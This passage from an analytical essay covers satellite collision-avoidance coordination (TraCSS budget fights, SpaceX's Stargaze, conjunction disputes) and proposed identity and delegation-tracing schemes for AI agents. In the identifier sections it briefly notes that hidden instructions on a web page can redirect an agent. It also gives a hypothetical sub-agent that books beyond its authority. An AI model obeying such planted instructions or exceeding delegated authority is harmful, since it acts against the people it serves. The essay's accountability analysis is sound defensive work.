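The office's budget was then about $65 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Industry lobbies to protect Commerce space office at risk of cuts* reported that the second Trump administration proposed cutting it to $10 million for fiscal 2026 and cancelling TraCSS. The office received $52.5 million. In April 2026 the administration again proposed a cut, to $11 million for 2027, which is covered in ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*.

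The office's director, Taylor Jordan, gave Congress a different account in July, saying that the work would continue under the proposed budget and that the office was considering user fees and a contractor-owned system, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. An anonymous industry source told FedScoop that TraCSS was already essentially operational and that it was unclear why the office did not say so.

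Operators have kept joining TraCSS, which had 17 pilot organisations in February 2026 and 52 in June. Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that it had more than 70 in August but remained in pilot mode because of budget uncertainty. By December the Office of Space Commerce counted 94 organisations with more than 15,635 satellites. One of them, SpaceX, runs more than 11,000 satellites, so the satellite count makes participation look broader than it is. Fourteen national governments also have accounts, including Brazil, Germany and South Korea, but China and Russia are not on the list.

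In its 2026 budget documents, the administration justified cancelling TraCSS by arguing that private companies had already shown they had the capability and the business model to supply tracking data and traffic services. Companies could offer a free basic service and charge for a more personal one. The administration also blamed its predecessor for failing to finish a government system in time.

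Seven trade groups, representing some 450 companies, asked Congress to keep the programme. One of them was the Space Data Association, whose members already pool their own data. The groups warned that the military would otherwise have to take the work back. Industry leaders also argued that a commercial market for tracking data largely does not exist, because European and Chinese governments give the data to their operators for free, The Space Review reported. DalBello said that private firms might want the work but were not ready for it, and that the administration was assuming they would "somehow magically" get paid.

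Air & Space Forces Magazine found it notable that even companies hoping to compete with TraCSS supported it. Their support is less surprising if the government is also a customer. LeoLabs (2025), a private tracking company, announced that the Commerce Department and the Space Force had signed a joint contract in September 2025 to license its catalogue. Several industry leaders had told Silverstein they favoured this kind of arrangement, in which the government buys data from companies and gives the results away. The trade groups' letter is therefore good evidence that companies want public money in the system, but weaker evidence that the government must run it.

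A larger gap in the administration's argument is that taxpayers would still pay for much of the observation. According to its documents, the administration expected private companies to use the part of the military catalogue that the government can release. Ending TraCSS would therefore privatise only the later steps, screening the catalogue and sending out warnings, which cost little compared with a worldwide network of radars.

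SpaceNexus' *TraCSS User Fees* reports the argument that user fees would give the system a dedicated source of money and protect it from yearly budget fights. But a warning also protects operators other than the one who receives it. If a small company doesn't pay and misses a warning, debris from a resulting collision endangers operators who did pay. Some of the satellite operators Silverstein interviewed made the same point, and operators of large fleets recognised that they would be less safe if smaller ones could afford only poor warnings. A fee on the basic service would therefore discourage the participation that makes it useful. Charging for extra analysis would do much less harm.

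### Relying on SpaceX

Stargaze strengthens the administration's case, because it shows that a private company can provide fast warnings for free. SpaceX also has good reasons to keep the service working. It has more satellites in orbit than anyone else, so debris threatens it most and it benefits most from knowing other operators' plans.

A government expert told Breaking Defense (*SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system*) that Stargaze is useful only in the lower part of low orbit, because star trackers are not telescopes. SpaceX says the service does not track every object in the public radar catalogues. An operator of communications satellites 36,000 kilometres up would still need warnings from someone else.

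SpaceX is also a party to many of the conjunctions it would report. If a Starlink satellite and a competitor's satellite were about to pass close to each other, the competitor would rely on SpaceX's estimate of the danger while negotiating with SpaceX over who should move. The competitor can recalculate the probability from the figures in the CDM, but it cannot check those figures without independent tracking. It also has to send its manoeuvre plans to a rival. DalBello welcomed Stargaze as a contribution to safety, but argued that the world still needs a neutral system that does not depend on one operator's "platform, incentives, or service terms".

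A free service from such a large company could also drive out the firms that would otherwise provide a second opinion. SpaceX has agreed to supply Stargaze observations in exchange for access to data from the military's High Accuracy Catalog, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), which relays reporting by Breaking Defense. Industry sources feared that the deal would disadvantage other tracking companies, although they had no evidence that it had changed Stargaze's products. A Space Force official said that SpaceX could use the catalog data internally but not for commercial benefit. The agreement is not public, so competitors cannot check its terms.

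For years, operators depended on a single provider, the US military, and worried about what it left out. Public systems such as TraCSS are not guaranteed either. The government provides TraCSS "as is", cannot be sued over its data, and has twice proposed to cut most of its budget. Operators are safest with several independent sources, and Stargaze is a valuable addition. But it would be a poor replacement for TraCSS, because operators in higher orbits would again depend mainly on military warnings, and SpaceX could change the terms for those in lower orbits.

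## Where orbital data sharing and coordination fail

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, up from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Pultarova. SpaceX (2026) gave the US communications regulator an unusually detailed account of that half-year, including 22 occasions when a satellite failed to reduce a risk as planned. The company is an interested party, because it wants the regulator to make other operators, some of them competitors, publish the same details, and to check the quality of the paths they share.

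### Missing and unreliable data

Operators upload their satellites' planned paths to Space-Track, the US military's website, but SpaceX reports that many satellites listed there have no planned path uploaded. Some operators of manoeuvring satellites stop uploading for long periods. Others share a path only when they are about to manoeuvre, after radar has revealed a dangerous close approach, or too late for anyone to screen it. Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details.

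The predicted paths that operators do share can be wrong. SpaceX has seen ephemerides that showed a satellite leaving orbit or following a long ellipse when it was actually in a stable circular orbit. A simple check would reject those. Understated uncertainty is harder to catch because the file looks normal. In the earlier example of a predicted 200-metre miss, reporting an uncertainty of 50 metres when it is really 100 would lower the calculated probability of collision below the usual threshold, so neither satellite would manoeuvre.

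Collision screening also has a gap after launch, because the screening required of launch companies ends before the military has catalogued the new satellites and begun its own checks. The gap lasts from a day to several weeks, depending on how many satellites the rocket releases and when. SpaceX releases its satellites at about 300 kilometres, where few others operate, arranges temporary catalogue numbers in advance and uploads their paths as soon as it can. It complains that many operators do not arrange the numbers or upload paths promptly.

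In December 2025, satellites from a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening or good predictions of their paths. Three times, a Starlink satellite could not reduce the collision risk from one of them as planned. Semafor's *Chinese and Starlink satellites nearly collide in space* (2025) reports that a Starlink satellite came within about 200 metres of a Chinese one that month.

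SpaceX gives a cause for each of its 22 failures, and they fall into four groups.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions, mostly for objects that do not manoeuvre | 12 |
| New satellites that nobody had screened or tracked well enough | 5 |
| A Space-Track outage that delayed the warning | 3 |
| A manoeuvring satellite with a missing or inaccurate ephemeris | 2 |

Only two of the failures came from the fault SpaceX complains about most. More than half involved poor radar tracking, and five of those concerned one object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an elongated orbit. Better sensors would help with such objects, but asking operators to share more would do little, because there are usually no planned manoeuvres to share.

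However, the table probably understates the harm done by operators that share no data. Starlink satellites usually avoid those operators' satellites successfully, so the usual result is an extra manoeuvre rather than a failure. A failure in the table means that the risk stayed above SpaceX's target, which is far stricter than the industry's usual threshold, so it wasn't necessarily a near miss. There was about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

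The ten objects that Starlink avoided most often caused 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. All ten are satellites, and four belong to one company, Satellogic. SpaceX doesn't report how many of those manoeuvres better data would have prevented.

In October 2026 SpaceX reported, according to WFTV, that over six months Starlink satellites had about 164,000 close approaches, or roughly 900 a day, within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days after such a manoeuvre. Because a close approach can still leave several kilometres between two satellites, the figure mainly shows how often a surprise was possible and is weak evidence of how often a collision was likely.

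Other operators sometimes dispute SpaceX's accounts of their behaviour. On 1 April 2026, SpaceX complained to the regulator that Amazon and the launch company Arianespace had released 32 internet satellites above their authorised altitude, according to European Spaceflight's *SpaceX Files FCC Complaint Over Ariane 64 Amazon LEO Launch*. SpaceX said that poor screening had forced Starlink satellites to make 30 avoidance manoeuvres within hours of the February launch. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported that Amazon denied breaking any rules or industry standards and said SpaceX had caused the congestion by lowering its own satellites. Amazon also pointed out that SpaceX had launched three Amazon missions to similar altitudes in 2025 without objecting.

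Six months before the complaint, representatives of both companies had told a conference in Sydney how closely they worked together on safety. The companies share their planned paths, so the problem was not a general lack of data. Tracking data could show whether the 30 manoeuvres took place, but not which company should have planned differently.

### How 9,000 metres became 60

In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at a safe distance of about 9,000 metres. The other satellite was manoeuvring, but its operator did not share its planned path. Five hours before the closest approach, that satellite manoeuvred again, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres.

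The manoeuvre may have been tiny. A push along the direction of travel slightly changes how long each orbit takes, so the satellite drifts further from its predicted position with every orbit. After a time t, a change in speed of Δv moves it about 3 × Δv × t along its path. Five hours is 18,000 seconds, so a change of only 17 centimetres per second would put the satellite about nine kilometres from where an otherwise good prediction placed it, assuming the whole shift was along its path.

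SpaceX did not publish the probability of collision. With the combined radius of 10 metres and uncertainty of 100 metres from the earlier examples, a predicted miss of 60 metres gives a probability of about 42 in 10,000. Most operators would move their satellite at about 1 in 10,000.

SpaceX's tracking service, Stargaze, detected the other satellite's manoeuvre, calculated its new path and sent new warnings. The Starlink satellite planned its own avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the detection. Every eight hours, the US military screens the paths that operators submit, so its next screening might have come after the two satellites had passed each other. SpaceX adds that waiting for a person to approve the avoidance manoeuvre might also have taken too long.

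SpaceX told this story to promote Stargaze and did not name the other satellite, so the account is hard to check. But the case for sharing plans doesn't depend on the details. Fast detection left about four hours to respond. If the other operator had planned its manoeuvre a day ahead and uploaded the path, both sides would have seen the danger before the satellite moved.

### When nobody knows whom to call

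In June 2025 Malaysia's space regulator told the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs that a Malaysian satellite might collide with a North Korean one within 24 hours. The predicted miss distance was 75 metres, and the Malaysian satellite could not manoeuvre. The office passed the warning to North Korea. It also asked experts from the Space Data Association and the tracking company Digantara to check the data, and they advised turning the Malaysian satellite to reduce the risk. The North Korean operator then moved its satellite. The office's director recounts these events in *Statement by Aarti Holla-Maini* (2025).

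The office had handled another case in the previous six months. Trackers expected an American satellite and a Chinese-registered one to pass about three kilometres apart, and it was unclear whom to contact, so the office asked its Chinese counterparts. The pass may well have been harmless, but without a contact the two sides could not compare predictions or agree not to move their satellites.

Both cases ended well, but Holla-Maini told UN member states that her office "is not a hotline" for space traffic. The office was short of money at the time, and nobody had set it up to relay urgent warnings. She asked governments to create an international committee for the job. In the Malaysian case, the warning had to pass through a regulator, a UN office and a foreign government in less than a day, and it helped only because the North Korean satellite could move.

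Large companies also have trouble reaching other operators. Amazon's head of space safety estimated that about 1,500 working satellites pass through the orbits of its internet network, and that Amazon had contact details for only half of them, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. Even a correct phone number may not be enough. When Amazon called a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said they hadn't ordered anything from Amazon. A Korean-speaking employee eventually cleared up the confusion.

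An executive of GalaxySpace, a Chinese satellite company, complained at the same conference that his company knew whom to call about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. This suggests that the gap is organisational, since operators already have contacts for avoiding radio interference. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates frequencies, was planning to help the main operators in low orbit exchange direct contacts for safety too.

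When an operator has listed no contact, SpaceX looks for another way to reach it and, if that fails, moves its own satellite. This works as long as at least one side can manoeuvre and will. These cases weaken the fourth premise of the argument about AI agents, that a warning reaches someone able to act, because it does not always hold even in satellite tracking, the field that inspired it.

### The dispute over China's space station

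Two sides can also disagree about whether there was any danger. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its crewed space station had needed to avoid Starlink satellites twice. The first, Starlink-1095, had descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382 before a close encounter on 1 July. The second, Starlink-2305, was manoeuvring continuously when the station avoided it on 21 October. China said it did not know the satellite's plans and could not easily estimate the error in its predicted path, so the station moved to protect the astronauts.

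The United States replied in January 2022 that its military had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency notification was needed. It said it would have sent any such notification to China's designated contact. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact the US military, SpaceX or any other American body before the complaint. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no reply.

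Public orbital data support part of China's account. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell found that both close passes would have happened as described, at a distance of about a kilometre or less, if the station had stayed on course (*The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision*, The Space Review, 2022). Starlink-1095 seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre at about the same time as the station, apparently without any communication between the two sides. Starlink-2305 does not seem to have made one.

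McDowell's findings don't refute the American reply, because a pass within a kilometre can have a low probability of collision if both paths are known well. The US military may have had better information about SpaceX's plans than China did. But The Space Review notes that NASA protects the International Space Station with an imaginary box measuring 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres. A predicted pass within one kilometre would fall well inside that box and cause concern, and China had good reason to be as careful with its own crew.

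Neither government published the exact distances or its calculations, so outsiders can't tell how large the risk was. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, told Breaking Defense that operators use different models and have different ideas of acceptable risk. She suggested a common baseline, perhaps for crewed spacecraft, that would oblige both sides to share information. That seems sensible because China and the United States would not have to agree on when to move.

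The communication failure is easier to judge than the risk. In November 2021 SpaceX said that it gave the State Department information about close approaches but did not know what happened to it afterwards. In February 2022 China began publishing its station's orbit daily. This helped others predict the station's position, but the compact format China chose is too imprecise for reliable collision checks.

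### No general rule about who moves

Satellites have no equivalent of the international maritime rule that requires one of two ships on crossing courses to give way. Breaking Defense reported in 2022 that the United States had no national threshold for when an operator should move a satellite, and no rule for which of two active satellites should move. UN guidelines did not settle these questions either.

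Without a rule for which satellite should move, each operator may wait for the other, or both may move and make things worse. In September 2019 ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, to avoid a Starlink satellite. Several days earlier, when the probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000, the two operators had agreed by email that neither needed to move. The probability then rose above 1 in 1,000, and ESA had to act alone. SpaceX said that a fault in its on-call paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

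A 2021 dispute shows how hard it can be to work out afterwards who did what. OneWeb's internet satellites operate at about 1,200 kilometres and have to climb through Starlink's orbits at about 550. On 30 March OneWeb reported several "red alerts" from the US military, which put the chance of a collision with a Starlink satellite at 1.3%, according to the Space.com article *SpaceX and OneWeb satellites didn't have a close call in space*. That was 130 times the usual threshold for a manoeuvre.

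Early reports said the satellites had come within 60 metres of each other. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*, SpaceX told the regulator that the true distance was more than 1,000 metres and that the event was neither urgent nor a close call. Both figures could be right if 60 metres was the distance predicted before OneWeb moved its satellite and more than 1,000 metres was the actual distance afterwards.

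The companies also gave conflicting impressions of why SpaceX had switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance system. OneWeb's head of government affairs first said that SpaceX did it so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely. According to SpaceNews, he later said that SpaceX had told OneWeb that SpaceX could do nothing to avoid a collision, and had switched the system off for that reason. The first explanation makes technical sense, because an operator planning a manoeuvre needs the other satellite to stay on its predicted path, and an automatic system might change that path at the last moment.

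When a Starlink satellite and another operator's satellite risk colliding, SpaceX usually moves its own, partly because it acts on risks so small that most operators would not consider moving. According to SpaceX, outside its special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times between December 2025 and May 2026. But if one company always gives way, others have less reason to improve their data, and the arrangement depends on that company's satellites continuing to work.

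### Agreements on who holds still

NASA and SpaceX agreed in advance that SpaceX would make all the avoidance manoeuvres needed between their two fleets. NASA shares its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to them, which leaves time for normal screening. Hejduk and colleagues report that this arrangement has worked, although it puts the whole burden of manoeuvring on SpaceX and prevents NASA from changing its plans at short notice.

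SpaceX divides responsibility differently with some operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits on their way elsewhere. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision until shortly before the predicted encounter, when SpaceX takes over. Suppose a climbing satellite is due to pass near a Starlink satellite in two days. The climbing satellite's operator is the first to act. If the satellite's thrusters fail or the manoeuvre doesn't reduce the risk enough, SpaceX can still move the Starlink satellite.

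Dividing the time before a conjunction between two operators gives both a chance to prevent a collision without having to confer about every conjunction. It also obscures how often each operator moved for the other, as SpaceX acknowledges. The arrangement suits a fleet that can respond within hours, but two operators that both need a day's notice could not divide the time this way.

For years NASA had no such understanding with China. When it expected a close pass, it sent a note asking China not to maneuver while NASA did, and often got no reply. Once, China maneuvered anyway, but no harm resulted. The Wolf Amendment, a US law, adds to the difficulty by preventing most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies.

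On 1 October 2025, China's space agency warned NASA of a possible satellite collision for the first time, offering to move its own satellite and recommending that NASA's hold still. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, announced the message the next day and said his colleagues had celebrated. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, a Space.com article, described it as a sign that China's tracking had become good enough to detect such close approaches and coordinate a response.

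One message isn't enough to establish a regular practice. The Space Review said it was unclear whether China's policy had changed out of concern for safety or because China, now launching large networks of its own, had more to lose. For other operators, the motive may matter less than whether the messages continue. "Hold still" is also a modest request, which rivals can accept without revealing much because they only have to keep to a path the sender has already predicted.

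### Two automated fleets: Starling and Starlink

Agreements like these are harder to keep when software on both sides plans the manoeuvres. Starlink satellites update their plans far more often than the military screens for conjunctions. If another fleet updates its plans equally often, each satellite may respond to a path the other has already abandoned, and the two could steer into each other. Making one fleet responsible for avoidance isn't enough, because the other might make a routine orbit correction at the same moment. Of all the problems in orbit, this one most resembles an encounter between two AI agents.

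NASA's Starling, a group of four experimental satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, was due to launch into the middle of Starlink's orbits. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but some close approaches remained. It then worked with SpaceX and the software company Emergent Space Technologies on a trial of direct coordination between the fleets.

One design uses a central computer on the ground to hold the latest planned path of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new path, the computer compares it with all the others and sends any warnings to both sides, with a target of less than a minute. An operator can submit a path as a test, as a plan to adopt only if it creates no serious conjunction, or as a firm intention.

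The team first thought the computer should accept only paths free of serious conjunctions, but Hejduk and colleagues explain why they gave this up. Satellites that cannot manoeuvre and changes in the upper atmosphere would create new conjunctions anyway. The rule would also put the burden on whichever operator submitted a path next, so operators that updated their data often would have to move more often, even though frequent updates make everyone safer.

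A central authority could instead decide who should move by weighing each satellite's fuel, mission and abilities. The team rejected this too, because operators would have to reveal private details and obey decisions that the authority had no power to enforce. They expected countries to refuse. They settled on a shared board that lists each serious conjunction with one of three entries:

- "None" means that neither operator has taken responsibility yet.
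- "Claimed" means that one operator has promised to move and will soon submit a new path, so the other should avoid changing course.
- "Refused" means that an operator will not move, perhaps because its satellite can't, because there is too little time, or because it considers the risk acceptable.

Even a refusal is useful, because the other operator then knows to act. After a claim, the computer checks that the new path removes the danger and creates no other serious conjunction. If the risk rises again, the board shows that the conjunction needs attention. Licensing agencies can later inspect the record and deal with operators that habitually leave the work to others.

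The trial was due to run for nine months from January 2024. The team planned to lower the risk threshold so that harmless passes would test the system. People would monitor the system and could switch it off, and staff would handle any serious conjunction by hand. Hejduk and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper before the trial, so it supports the reasoning behind the protocol but offers no evidence of how well the protocol performed in orbit.

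Operators can still game the protocol. If one operator must decide 24 hours before an encounter and the other only 12 hours before, the second can wait until the first has to move. The record would show a pattern of waiting, but a licensing agency would have to choose to act on it. NASA and SpaceX had agreed to cooperate from the start, but another operator might not submit its paths. Its satellites would then never appear on the board, and everyone else would have to track them and move around them as before.

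## Identifiers for AI agents

The argument's first premise is that each agent has a name that can be traced to someone responsible. In satellite tracking, a catalogue number refers to one solid object, which stays a single object unless it breaks up. An AI agent can start copies of itself, hand work to other agents, switch to a different model and disappear within seconds, so it is much less clear what its name should refer to.

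### Five things a name could refer to

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's agent to arrange a trip. The agent runs on a model that the company rents from an AI developer. The agent starts three sub-agents, one to look for flights, one for a hotel and one for a car. The hotel sub-agent then books the same non-refundable room type twenty times. Different identifiers would help the hotel answer different questions.

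| What the identifier names | The question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The model | Have other companies' agents made this mistake with the same model? |
| The software built on it | Does this version of the travel company's program have a fault? |
| The running instance | Which of the four agents made the bookings, and what had it read beforehand? |
| The operator | Whom can the hotel call to stop the agent? |
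| The principal | Who asked for the trip, and what did they allow the agent to do? |

A hotel that knew only which model made a booking could not tell which of the developer's customers to complain to, and blocking the model would shut out all of them. The sub-agent's own number would distinguish its bookings from those of other travellers' agents. But the sub-agent has probably finished by the time the hotel complains, so the number helps only if the travel company kept a record of what the sub-agent did.

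The first premise depends most on knowing who the operator is, because the operator, here the travel company, can stop the agent and fix the fault. The hotel might still need to reach the traveller, who may have ordered twenty rooms on purpose.

Some designs combine several levels of identifier. In *AGTP Identifier Chain*, Hood (2026) proposes a permanent Agent-ID, which shows "what acted", and an Owner-ID, which leads to the legal identity of the person or organisation accountable for the agent. Every request has to carry both. Further numbers can identify the session, the task and the individual action.

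### An ID for each running instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session, because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently. This can happen, for example, if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks one of the sessions. A user account covers everything that one user's agents do, and an access token issued by a website identifies the agent only on that site.

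Their ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, which in the simplest version joins a number for the system to a number for the instance. The attributes are any useful information about the instance, such as past incidents, safety test results, the instructions it is working under, or its links to other instances. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes:

- a document describing the system;
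- a database of incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of the instances that created this one and of those it has created.

With these links, the hotel sub-agent's ID would lead back to the travel company's main agent.

The company that runs an AI agent would issue its ID and send it with the agent's requests. The recipient needs protection against three attacks. Encrypted web connections already prevent attackers from altering an ID in transit. A digital signature would expose an ID that an attacker invented and attributed to a well-known company. To stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the company can tie the ID cryptographically to each piece of the original agent's output.

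An ID can pass all these checks and still carry wrong information. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also pick AI companies that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one.

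The proposal recommends limited experiments rather than requiring IDs for every agent. IDs seem most justified for agents that can do a lot of damage, such as those that make large payments or contact people. A bank could still serve agents without IDs but limit how many requests it accepts from them. The proposal leaves open how people who run agents on their own computers would get IDs. One model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections.

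### How the Agent Name Service works

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a more detailed design, with working software. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) first described it as a directory for finding and checking agents. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues revised the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (April 2026). They include engineers from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Cisco, which makes network equipment.

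Their example is a company's payment agent that receives an instruction to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. Before paying, it has to find out whether the invoicing agent really belongs to the supplier. ANS would work like this:

1. The supplier picks a name for its agent that combines a version number with an internet domain, such as version 1.0.0 at invoices.supplier.example. It also creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps one private and submits the other.
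2. A registration authority, the organisation that handles registrations, checks that the supplier controls the domain. It does this by asking the supplier to publish a particular code there.
3. The authority arranges two certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a name. One secures connections to the domain, as on any website. The other covers the agent's full name, including the version.
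4. The authority enters the registration in a public transparency log. The log's operator can add entries, but anyone who checks can detect a change to an old one.
5. When the two agents connect, each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, without revealing the key.
6. The payment agent checks the log to confirm that the invoicing agent's certificate matches a current registration.

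An agent that passes these checks holds a key that somebody registered for that domain, and the log records which version they declared and when. If the domain changes hands, the authority must revoke the old registration once it detects the change. The link to an operator is therefore fairly strong, provided that the domain can be traced to a real organisation.

Courtney and colleagues warn that an impostor could set up a look-alike domain with a valid website certificate. A basic ANS registration also requires only control of a domain, so the impostor could register the look-alike and pass every check. The supplier can add stronger evidence, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a number that refers to one company whatever domains it uses. But this evidence is optional, so the payment agent still has to get the supplier's correct domain from another source, perhaps the original contract.

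The system also requires trust in its operator, because an organisation that runs both the registration authority and the log could forge entries. Courtney and colleagues propose regularly publishing fingerprints of the log on an independent ledger, so that outsiders could at least detect later changes to the log.

### Delegation chains

A certificate can show that an agent belongs to the travel company, but not that the traveller agreed to pay for twenty rooms. In ANS, a separate digital token carries a person's permission. Permission becomes harder to trace when it passes through a series of agents, which engineers call a delegation chain.

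*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents was at fault.

Their solution is for each party to keep its own records and pass on a shared reference number that links them. One type of record shows who gave authority to whom, for what and until when. In the hotel example, the main agent might have allowed the sub-agent to make one booking within the next ten minutes. The record would then show that the sub-agent went beyond its authority. If the main agent had set no limit, the fault would lie further up the chain.

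Each agent in a chain should pass on no more authority than it received. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, a technical proposal from August 2026, points out that outsiders often cannot check this, because in many systems only the organisation that issued the permission enforces the limit. A hotel, for example, would have to take a travel company's word that a sub-agent was allowed to book. Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept that their scheme fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

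### Standards work and official calls in 2026

Most of these designs are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so publication there does not mean that the IETF has endorsed it. Several IETF groups worked on parts of the problem in 2026:

- The OAuth group maintains the standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. It met repeatedly in September to examine whether old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement, according to Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*.
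- A group called WIMSE is writing a standard for credentials that tie a running program's identity to a key. In July its authors were making final revisions and hoped to finish before November, the IETF minutes show.
- The Web Bot Auth group is developing a cryptographic way for automated programs to identify themselves to websites, as Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, explains.

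Work on recording delegation is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind requested an IETF session on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The session still got a place at the November meeting in San Francisco, as an exploratory discussion rather than a working group. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for open debate about the scope of the work and excluded presentations of draft solutions, so a common standard for delegation records is probably still some way off.

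Engineers at the same meeting had not settled what an agent's identifier should refer to. OAuth already gives each app an identifier, but the standard has not always been precise about whether this refers to the software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the question together. When an agent creates a sub-agent, what a service learns about the agent contacting it depends on which meaning is used.

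Officials have begun to ask for agent IDs as well. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that includes AI agents. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) compares the requirement to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies and that the intelligence community planned to start testing tools in the autumn. Later that month the US standards institute NIST published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on why AI agents need a strong identity foundation.

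Industry groups are building alternatives. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops open identity standards, took over a framework called KYA-OS, in which agents carry signed credentials stating what they may do. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) reports that early demonstrations let a shop verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. With several schemes under development, one agent could end up with several unrelated names, whereas satellite operators can refer to most objects by their US catalogue numbers.

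### Five hard cases

A criminal who copied an agent's program and claimed its name would fail the ANS checks unless they also had the private key. Copies made by the operator are harder to tell apart, because an ANS name covers one version of the software at one domain, and a thousand copies can share it. The name still leads to the operator, but a hotel cannot use it to block only the copy that has gone wrong. The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose would distinguish the copies, but a user can break the link between an old instance and a new one by pasting the old conversation into a fresh session.

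The ANS draft aims to complete a typical registration in under two minutes and handle 1,000 an hour. A sub-agent that runs for five seconds would finish before it was registered, and an operator that started 1,000 sub-agents a minute would need 60 times that capacity. New satellites can wait weeks for a catalogue number, but they are still in orbit when it arrives.

It makes more sense to register the travel company's software once and let the company issue a short-lived credential to each sub-agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design uses such credentials. The hotel could then see which company vouched for the sub-agent and store that with the booking. The first premise still holds, because the company remains responsible after the sub-agent has stopped.

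An agent can keep the same name after its model or prompt changes. ANS requires a new version number and certificate whenever the operator changes the agent's software, but it relies on the operator to declare the change. If the supplier quietly replaces the model behind its invoicing agent, the old certificate remains valid. The planned monitoring service would compare only published records, without checking the running program. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work, which might use secure hardware that can prove which program it is running.

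Giving an agent a new identifier whenever its software changes would still miss some changes in its behaviour, which also depends on what its user asks and what it reads. A web page with hidden instructions, for example, can redirect an agent without altering its software. No practical scheme could issue a new identifier after every sentence an agent reads, so investigators need a record of the instructions the agent received as well as an identifier for the version its operator released.

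A faulty version of an agent may also stay valid after its replacement arrives. GoDaddy's descriptions of its own ANS registry differ on when the old version's certificate stops working. *Building trust at internet scale* says it stops immediately, while *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* says users have 24 to 72 hours to switch. The April draft sets no deadline. Operators can revoke a dangerous version themselves, but only if they know it is dangerous.

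A thief who obtains the supplier's private key can pass the key check as the supplier's agent. The draft aims for a revocation to take effect within five minutes, but the five minutes start only when someone reports the theft. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage. Tying a credential to a key that never leaves the operator's machine also helps, because a thief who intercepts only the credential cannot use it.

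A stolen ID can lead investigators to an innocent operator. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse users who lack the money or expertise to defend themselves. They therefore say an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

Many agents work through a browser where the person they act for has already signed in. The website receives the same login cookie that it would receive from that person, so its records of a ticket purchase, for example, show only the customer. When Kühlewind proposed the work on delegation, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at the company cred.ninja, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses a cookie or an ordinary access key. The proof of who delegated what to whom can end at such a step.

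Detecting agents that show no identifier is a separate problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that a website could demand an ID from any visitor that fails a test for being human, but they acknowledge that software has become good at passing such tests. The website can still contact the account holder, who may be able to say which agent they used. That is enough to investigate a bad purchase, though probably too slow to stop one.

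### Whether identifiers expose the principal

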